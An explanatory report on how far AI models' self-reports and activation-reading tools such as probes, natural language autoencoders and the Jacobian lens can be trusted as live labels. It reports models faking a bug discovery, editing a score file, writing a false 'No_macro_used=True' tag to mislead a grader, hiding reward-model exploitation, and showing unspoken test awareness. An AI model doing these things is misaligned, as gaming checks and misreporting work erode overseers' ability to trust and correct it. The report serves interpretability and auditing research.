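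They also re-examined a test similar to the panel's source label. In the original study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model was given a false statement, such as one placing France's capital in Rome. From a few examples, it had to predict whether its activations favoured its own knowledge or the statement, and how strongly. Llama 3-70B placed this preference in the correct one of three categories 46% of the time. A simple classifier that was given only the words "France" and "Rome", with no access to the model's processing of the sentence, was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3-27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. So when an assistant reports that it relied on memory rather than the briefing, it may be basing that report on how well known the facts are.

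Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard than privileged access. They require evidence that a model represents its own states *as* states, since a one-line program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold. This standard matters a great deal for deciding whether models introspect, but less for the panel, where a reliable alarm would be useful even if it worked like a thermostat. The alarm in these experiments can't yet distinguish a strange state from a strange prompt. "Something unusual is affecting this reply" might one day be a workable label, but "I am thinking about the traders" would require the model to identify what triggered the alarm, which models do poorly.

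### The same situation in different words

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, found that models' reports of their own states changed with the description of a tool. Four commercial models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each tool call, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

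In half of the 80 main runs, the model could also call a tool described as clearing its internal caches and returning it to a neutral state. In the other half, it could call a tool that checked the system's status. Neither tool changed the task, which stayed impossible, so a rating that tracks the state of the task should not improve after either one. The table shows the average change in rating from the call to the tool to the next call. The last column is for models instructed to ignore the wording and rate only their progress.

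| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the status check | "Reset" tool, told to ignore the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | too few uses |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

In one typical case, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (rated 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (rated 3). The tool's description caused most of the drop. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's response neutral, the average drop was 1.29 points, compared with 1.17 for the full version.

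The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used the reset when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. The status check helps rule this out, but Opus used it only 10 times and Gemini 11. For GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with, the difference between the two tools could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference is stronger for the other three models, though borderline for Grok.

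Szeider notes that the task didn't change, but the model's internal state may have. The tool's description might have altered the model's processing, and the ratings might have reflected that change accurately, much as a patient can feel less pain after taking a sugar pill and report it truthfully. The ratings alone can't show whether this happened. Either way, a panel that saw "confident" beside a reply couldn't treat the label as evidence that the reply was good.

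A builder can run the same kind of test on confidence labels by asking the assistant about the congestion charge, then asking again in a fresh conversation that includes the notice "calibration complete". If "confidence: 80%" becomes "confidence: 90%" over repeated runs, the notice is changing the number.

### What stated confidence is worth

Confidence labels are the state reports that people are most likely to want, and the easiest to compare with the facts. A model is calibrated if its claims turn out to be true as often as its confidence implies:

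P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p

Good calibration isn't enough to make the labels useful. Suppose 70 of the assistant's 100 claims are true and it labels every one "70%". It is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't show which claims to doubt. Now suppose it labels the true claims "95%" and the false ones "85%". Its calibration is poor, but anyone who noticed the pattern could separate the true claims from the false ones without a mistake. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-monitoring, calls how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. This is easier for someone who knows the subject, so psychologists often divide a measure of sensitivity by a measure of how well the person does the task.

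The survey finds conflicting studies on whether models monitor themselves well. Several conclude that models are still far from judging their confidence effectively, and one, by Simhi and colleagues, found confident fabrications across all the models and tasks it examined. Szeider cites work by Obadinma and Zhu in which hostile prompts caused a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The panel's prompt includes whatever the other speakers have said, so even without a hostile prompt, the 80% may partly reflect how forcefully somebody has just disagreed.

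Much of this research uses single questions with known answers. Live discussion could well be harder, so the organisers would have to test their own assistant on questions like the panel's.

### Training a model to know when it is right

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer asked ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After the researchers fine-tuned the models for this task, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

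The improvement is large, but the two measurements aren't fully comparable. Before training, the model wrote its confidence as text. After training, a probe read the confidence from the activations, so the second measurement is an activation-based label in this report's terms.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. One candidate was accuracy, meaning the probability the model gives to the correct option. Another was consistency, meaning how concentrated its probabilities are on any one option, right or wrong. With M options and entropy H, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are,

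consistency = 1 − H / log M

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of about 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.01.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence tracked accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it hadn't trained on, its confidence tracked consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The trained model was badly overconfident where it reliably picked the same wrong answer. Yax and colleagues also found that models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking consistency when tested on science and medicine questions.

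The models therefore seem to have learned two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can judge its consistency on any question from its own internal state, a skill that appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. The ability to track accuracy came later and worked mainly on questions similar to those in training. Yax and colleagues compare this second kind to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model succeed and fail at certain topics. They argue that a model that holds a false belief as firmly as a true one may have no internal sign that the belief is wrong.

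Every congestion charge is somewhat different, so the panel's questions would probably be far from any training set. If the assistant had been trained to report its confidence, an "80%" would then mostly reflect how likely it is to stick to its claim. That is useful to know, but the label should read "would very likely give the same answer again", which a builder can check by asking the same question repeatedly.

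The training left the adapted model unable to answer questions, so a live system would need the original model for the reply and the adapted model for the label. The study also covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without a chain of thought. Larger models that reason before they answer might learn something different.

### Training a model to explain its own computations

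Accuracy is a fact about the world as well as about the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead trained models on questions that researchers can answer by experiment on the model alone:

- what kind of text activates a given direction in the activations
- how the output changes if someone replaces the activations at one point with those from another text
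- how the answer changes if someone deletes part of the prompt, such as a hint

For each question, they ran the experiment on a target model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained an explainer to predict the result. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model. For the first question, the software passed the direction to the explainer as if it were a word in the prompt. (Methods that use a second model to put activations into words work in a similar way.)

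The table's scores for that question measure how well an explainer's description predicts where a direction is active, with 100 as a perfect correlation. The explainers were trained on single features, which are directions that tend to stand for one recognisable thing. Whole activations and differences between activations were new kinds of input for them.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
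|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

The gains carry over to new kinds of input, although the trained copy beats the untrained one by only about 6 points on whole activations. The trained copy also beats a model almost nine times its size on both unfamiliar kinds, which supports the idea of privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, does as well as the trained copy. The advantage may come from having similar internals, which help the explainer interpret the target's vectors, rather than from any special relation a model has to itself. Li and colleagues also report that explainers do better the more they resemble the target.

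They also found an advantage for self-explanation on the other two questions. The question about deleting part of the prompt matters most for the panel, because deletion is the way to check a label such as "I would not have said this without the 15% figure".

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how a model's behaviour would differ if something in the prompt changed. Each model learned from claims about itself and, separately, from claims about the other. Training substantially improved their judgements, both on new prompts from the training source and on prompts from a different source. But each model became as good at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself, so there was no sign of privileged access.

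This is disappointing for anyone hoping that a model can observe its own internal states, but useful for a builder. If an outside model can learn to predict the effect of the shop owner's objection as well as the assistant can, it can write the label while the assistant continues the argument. The builder can then train or replace the labelling model without changing the assistant.

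## Reading labels from a model's activations

An activation-based label is a measurement of the assistant's activations that software has converted into a percentage, a list of words or a sentence. The shop owner can appear in such a label even if the assistant doesn't mention her. But the conversion can go wrong, and mistakes are harder to notice when the result is a fluent sentence.

### From numbers to a percentage

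The simplest converter is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a stands for the activations at one token and one layer, w for the weights and b for a constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without some property, then uses a standard procedure to adjust w and b until p is close to 1 where the property is present and close to 0 where it's absent.

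Suppose the panel's organisers want to show whether the assistant represents the current speaker as a trader. This example uses three activations, though a real model has thousands at each layer. If the activations are (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, 1.2) and b is −0.6, then z = 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.3. That gives p = 0.79, and the screen shows "speaker is a trader: 79%". If the next message lowers only the first activation, from 2 to 0.5, z drops to 0.1 and the screen shows 52%.

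The 79% measures how closely the activations resemble those from the training examples about traders. It's a probability in the ordinary sense only if the builder has checked that readings of 79% are right about 79% of the time. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it in its reply.

### TalkTuner, a live display of the chatbot's picture of its user

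*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat interface called TalkTuner that uses probes like this. A panel beside the conversation shows what the chatbot seems to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. All four read "unknown" until the conversation contains enough information. The chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, is very old by today's standards, but the project covered every stage from training the probes to watching people use them.

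To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They couldn't find a suitable collection, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, with instructions specifying attributes of the user, such as being male. They then used GPT-4 to infer the users' attributes from the text. Its inferences matched the instructions in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but its inferences about education were unreliable.

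At the end of each conversation, the software added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and the probe read the activations at the last word. Each category had its own probe, so the percentages for "adult" and "older adult" don't have to add up to 100%. The added words prompt the model to work out the user's age, so the reading could reflect what the model would infer if asked, even if it wasn't using that inference in its reply.

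Chen and colleagues also trained "control" probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, without the added words. Users could click an arrow to set an attribute, for example to make the chatbot treat them as male. The software then added a multiple of the control probe's weights to the activations, much as Lindsey inserted concepts, and the chatbot rewrote its reply.

To test whether this worked, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute. One asked how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 had to work out which reply belonged to which setting. Guessing would be right half the time.

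| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: replies told apart | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: replies told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes were better at changing replies. So the direction that best reveals an attribute isn't necessarily the best for changing how the model uses it. The accuracy figures are also slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best.

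Some of the changes were subtle. When someone asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The researchers then tried TalkTuner with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, who asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. This is well below the 94% to 98% in the table, but real people may reveal less about themselves than characters invented to display an attribute. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

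These figures compare the display with the user, but a label about the chatbot should be checked against the chatbot. One man complained that the chatbot took him for a woman and was suggesting dresses. The display had his gender wrong but correctly described how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, so 78% may understate how well the display described the chatbot.

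Participants strongly wanted to see the display (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.00). Nearly half found biased replies. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days when he set his status to low. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly. That is a weak reason to trust its advice, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still plan a bad trip. Five found it uncomfortable to see the inferences, and seven were worried about privacy. A public panel would have to be more careful, because everyone in the room would see what the assistant had inferred about the shop owner.

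### Flagging invented facts token by token

A probe can also run at every token of a reply, so it could be used to flag invented names, dates and figures as they appear. Suppose the panel assistant makes up a 2019 trial in Utrecht and says it cut traffic by 15%. The software could apply a probe for invented details to the activations at each token and underline "2019" and "15%" when the reading passes a threshold. This would add almost no delay, because with a model like the one behind TalkTuner, the probe would need about 5,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly 13 billion.

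Producing the training data takes the most work, because someone has to check every name, date and figure in a large number of replies and mark the false tokens. Accuracy across all tokens can be a misleading measure of the probe. If 4 of the 200 tokens in a reply belong to invented details, a probe that never flags anything is 98% accurate. A builder should instead measure the share of invented details that the probe flags and the share of its flags that are correct.

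A probe can only detect errors that leave some trace in the activations, and Yax and colleagues argued that a firmly held false belief may leave none. If they are right, a probe has a better chance of catching a figure the assistant improvised than one it learned incorrectly in training. The builder should test the two kinds of error separately. People on the panel also need to know that text without an underline is merely unflagged and may not have been checked.

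### Natural language autoencoders

A probe answers a single question that a researcher chose in advance. If nobody thought to train one for "giving way to an opponent", the display can't show it. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences, without a list of questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works:

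1. The target model reads a text, and the software copies its activations, h, at one token and one layer.
2. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the target model, receives h in its prompt in the place where a word would normally go. It then writes a description, d, made up of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads d and tries to produce the original activations.
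4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to h.

The objective is to make this error as small as possible:

error = average of ‖h − R(d)‖²

R(d) is the reconstruction. To put the error on a more useful scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activations, h̄:

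share of variance explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the description accounts for 70% of the variance. The versions for Anthropic's models reached between 60% and 80%. The formula compares only activations, so these percentages don't measure how many of the statements in the descriptions were true.

The objective also doesn't require readable English. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model reading the text would be processing. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. To check for a private code between the copies, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French.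 The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The descriptions still contain many false details. In one case, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

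One case study bears on source labels. The user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates which internal features contributed to an output, supported this account. A panel label reading "source: calculator" would therefore have been wrong, even though it matched the software's log.

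### Suspicions of a test that the model didn't mention

Safety tests are less informative if the model suspects it's being tested and behaves better as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 hadn't written down. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a grading model decide whether any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

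Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. In real conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was below 1%. In the paper, the rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions at Anthropic (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

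A transcript counts as aware if the grading model flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so small error rates add up. If the grading model wrongly flagged 1 description in 100, and the errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts without awareness would be flagged. The low rates in ordinary use suggest the real error rate is much lower. But the 26% depends on the choice of 50 tokens, and it doesn't mean the model was 26% sure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one test with another.

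The method also misses some of the model's awareness of being tested. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the method found less of this awareness than the model had stated in its own text. A sample of 50 tokens could easily miss a short remark in a reply of several thousand, but even descriptions from tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test. An empty label would therefore be weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

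The auditing results are modest. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditor model had to discover the single motive behind dozens of the target's odd habits. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions but not search the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations.

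This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The descriptions mostly helped it connect an odd habit to the motive, and didn't help it find significantly more of the habits. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that discussed the biases, searching worked well on its own and the descriptions added nothing.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens turns activations into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, either immediately or later on. In simplified notation:

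J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J is a table that records how much each activation in the final layer changes, on average, when an activation in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts, and over the current token and all later ones. The second line is almost the same as the formula for choosing the next token, except that J replaces all the layers in between. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, not just what one particular prompt makes it output next.

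For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped it for "ant". Each word in the lens has a direction in the activations, so they could measure how strongly "spider" and "ant" were present and exchange the two values, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer then changed from 8 to 6.

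Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step like this, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs, and that the swap doesn't work just because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8".

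The researchers also tested whether one swap would work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, where the lens had detected the original word only weakly.

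The most important experiment for a builder may be one in which the swap sometimes did nothing. The researchers gave the model several tasks based on passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

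A word can therefore appear in the list without affecting the reply. If "traders" appears just before the panel assistant offers a discount, "traders is among the active concepts" would be a fair label, but "reason: traders" wouldn't. To test whether "traders" was the reason, the builder would have to swap or remove it and see whether the discount goes away. The list may even include words unrelated to the reply. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the list included "orange".

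The lens sometimes shows that a model has information it isn't disclosing. In a session from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug, inserted a fake one, and presented it as a discovery, and the lens's list included "panic". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes another case in which the model edited a score file to improve its results, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. These cases make the lens promising for detecting invented facts, because the model has the information that they're false. But a listener who saw only the word "panic" could hardly guess what had happened.

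The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The words account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations, so the lens leaves most of the model's processing undescribed.

### Does a description explain anything?

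Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows that a description picks out the right activations, but not that it explains what they do. In their example, a verbaliser writes that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words, so the description might score just as well if the claim about the decision were false.

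Suppose the verbaliser describes the panel assistant's activations as "traders, lost custom, a discount; the assistant is giving way to the shop owner". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activations from the topics alone. If the assistant would have offered the discount anyway, the claim that it's giving way is false, but the score may not reflect this. Even if including the claim improves the reconstruction, that shows only that its wording brings the result closer to the original activations, not that the claim is true.

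This seems right about the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it. Šekrst and Geld also point out that deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text. One would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the subject and true claims tend to be the closest.

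The stronger evidence for the descriptions comes from experiments rather than the score. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The couplet ended with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. The edited description contained the word "mouse", though, so the experiment might only show that adding "mouse" to the activations makes the model write it.

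Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the description to say that the formula penalised even numbers, and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the description had apparently captured information about the reward that affected the model's choice.

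Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but they deny that this shows the state is a belief about the reward. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, might respond to the edit in the same way. The distinction is fair, but it matters less for a label such as "the stated reward affected this answer", which would be accurate in either case. A bigger worry is that small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and that the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

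The objection is weaker where the researchers found independent evidence for a specific claim. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that in some training examples the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. That doesn't prove every word of the descriptions, but a vague list of topics would have been much less likely to lead them to these examples.

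The objection is strongest for unspoken test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had three kinds of evidence for it:

- the method flagged tests more often than ordinary use
- pushing the activations towards or away from awareness moved the rate in the expected direction
- rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass all three checks. I think they're right that these checks can't show whether the model believed it was being tested.

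An experiment with the Jacobian lens narrows the gap somewhat, although it used a different model, Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" while the model worked through the blackmail test. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, though the model still declined in the large majority of runs. Whatever these directions represent therefore affects both what the model writes about being tested and how it behaves, which would be unlikely if they tracked only formatting.

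Šekrst and Geld suggest safeguards that would suit live labels. A display should separate the topics that identify a state from any claim about its role, and mark the claim as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. To test it, a builder can edit the claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the builder can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the assistant's activations and see whether the reply changes as the claim predicts. They also want builders to publish the rate of false statements about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often the harder claims about processing are wrong.

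### What limits live use

All these methods require access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for several open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small Jacobian lens example on an open model. With a commercial assistant, the company would usually have to provide the panel's labels.

The costs differ enormously:

| Method | What the screen can show | Extra work for each reading | Main risk |
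|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A percentage for one chosen property | One multiplication per activation | The property is present but the model doesn't use it |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single words | One table multiplication per layer, plus scores for the vocabulary | The reader misinterprets the words |
| Natural language autoencoder | Several short passages | About 500 tokens of generated text | The text includes false but plausible claims |

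At 50 tokens per second, one 500-token description would take ten seconds. Describing every token of a 200-token reply would mean generating 100,000 tokens. Generating the descriptions in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for complete transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

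Builders could instead use the descriptions before the event to find states worth watching, then train probes for those states. During the panel, only the probes would have to run, perhaps with one full description when somebody asks for it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalisers to answer direct questions about the activations, such as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points, and some answers were made up but stated confidently. The question gives the system material for a plausible answer, and Ericsson and Simon described the same problem in people.

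A single layer can also miss the relevant information. In the auditing experiment, descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits, such as favouring chocolate, but not the motive behind them. An autoencoder trained for one layer can't simply be reused on another. The Jacobian lens can read many layers, but its lists change between them. In a sum with two intermediate steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers, so a display that showed only the last number would omit the intermediate steps.

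Finally, a probe may be unreliable on conversations unlike its training data. TalkTuner's accuracy fell from at least 94% on invented conversations to 78% with real people, though some of the drop may have other causes. A probe trained on medical answers to detect invented details might do worse on answers about congestion charges, or respond to a speaker's dialect or heated tone instead. The organisers should label some replies from rehearsals by hand and test the probe on those.

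### Where Anthropic uses these methods

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and plans to include checks for unspoken test awareness in future audits. It has also applied the Jacobian lens to transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit. Audits are a much easier setting than a live panel because investigators work on recorded transcripts, can choose which passages to examine, and have time to check a suspicion with another method.

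In one case from the Mythos Preview audit, the model had to complete a training task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and wrote "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its code. Anyone who read the code could see that this label was false. The descriptions of the model's activations also indicated that it was treating the label as a way to mislead the grader, which nothing in its written output had disclosed.

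Such monitoring is harder to run continuously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out describing every token during a large training run, but think linear probes might need little enough compute to use at that scale.

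## Labelling the perspective the system speaks from

A perspective label like "speaking as: advocate" can mean several things. For example, there are at least five ways to describe whose viewpoint the assistant expresses in the sentence "A discount for local traders would keep the cost to shops low."

| Meaning of "perspective" | What the sentence would then be | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A role from the user or operator | The organisers set the assistant up as the transport department's guide, and a guide would mention discounts | The organisers' instructions |
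| A position argued on request | The moderator asked for a case in favour, and the discount strengthens it | The transcript |
| A summary of someone else's view | The briefing recommends a discount, and the assistant passes this on | The briefing |
| The default answer | The assistant would suggest a discount to anyone who asked about the charge | Reruns without the role |
| An answer bent towards the listener | The assistant suggests a discount because a shop owner has just objected | Reruns with a different listener |

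(The operator is whoever builds a product on the model, here the panel's organisers.) All five could be true at once, so a label that allows only one will often leave something out.

The records can prove that someone assigned a role, requested an argument or recommended a discount, but not that any of this produced the sentence. No document can show whether the assistant has a view of its own that differs from the advocate's.

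*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speakers know don't directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so it doesn't count as lying. On the panel, the moderator knows that the assistant is arguing a side. Someone who arrives late doesn't, but can learn this from a label.

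The label is even more useful when the audience can't see the instructions. Anthropic lets operators give Claude another name and personality, or have it produce one-sided material for debate practice. Operators can also keep their instructions confidential, although Claude should admit that they exist if someone asks. An accurate label would then be "operator instructions: present, not disclosed". The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so a builder still has to check whether it does.

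### Does the model have a view of its own?

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that a model first learns from its training text to simulate many people and characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the assistant has opinions in roughly the way a character in a novel does.

The best evidence that a model simulates a character comes from side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a desire to harm people. This side effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, although the code is essentially the same. That makes sense if training changes what kind of character the model is simulating, because someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who does it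 on request is just following instructions.

A second account is that training produces a stable default. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes training that puts traits and values into the weights to create "a stable base persona underneath every conversation". An experiment by Marks and colleagues supports this. They wrote the start of a user's message, saying that a coin flip would decide the model's task, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the message. Heads meant a simple question about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

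Across 50 versions of this test, the model consistently favoured the outcome it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. So the preference came from the assistant training, and it affected the text even when the model was writing the user's words. But most of us would expect a model to have a firm preference about poisoning a city, and the result doesn't show whether it has one about less extreme subjects, such as congestion charges.

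A default can also be stable because the model has learned certain phrases. The forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes an Anthropic system card on statements such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". When Anthropic traced these statements to the training data, it often found material about Claude's character, especially about uncertainty over consciousness. Anthropic called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and sometimes "overly performative".

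On the third account, there is no single view to find. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the writer nostalgebraist's argument that developers never coherently defined the assistant character, so models fill the gaps with conflicting patterns from their training. The contradictions in models' answers are probably the best evidence for this. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 being asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It agreed in its reasoning, answered "No", then apologised and said it was true. They think the model tried to simulate one character but failed to reconcile contradictory beliefs about it. The character may also vary with the language of the conversation, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports. The organisers of a bilingual panel should therefore test their labels in both languages.

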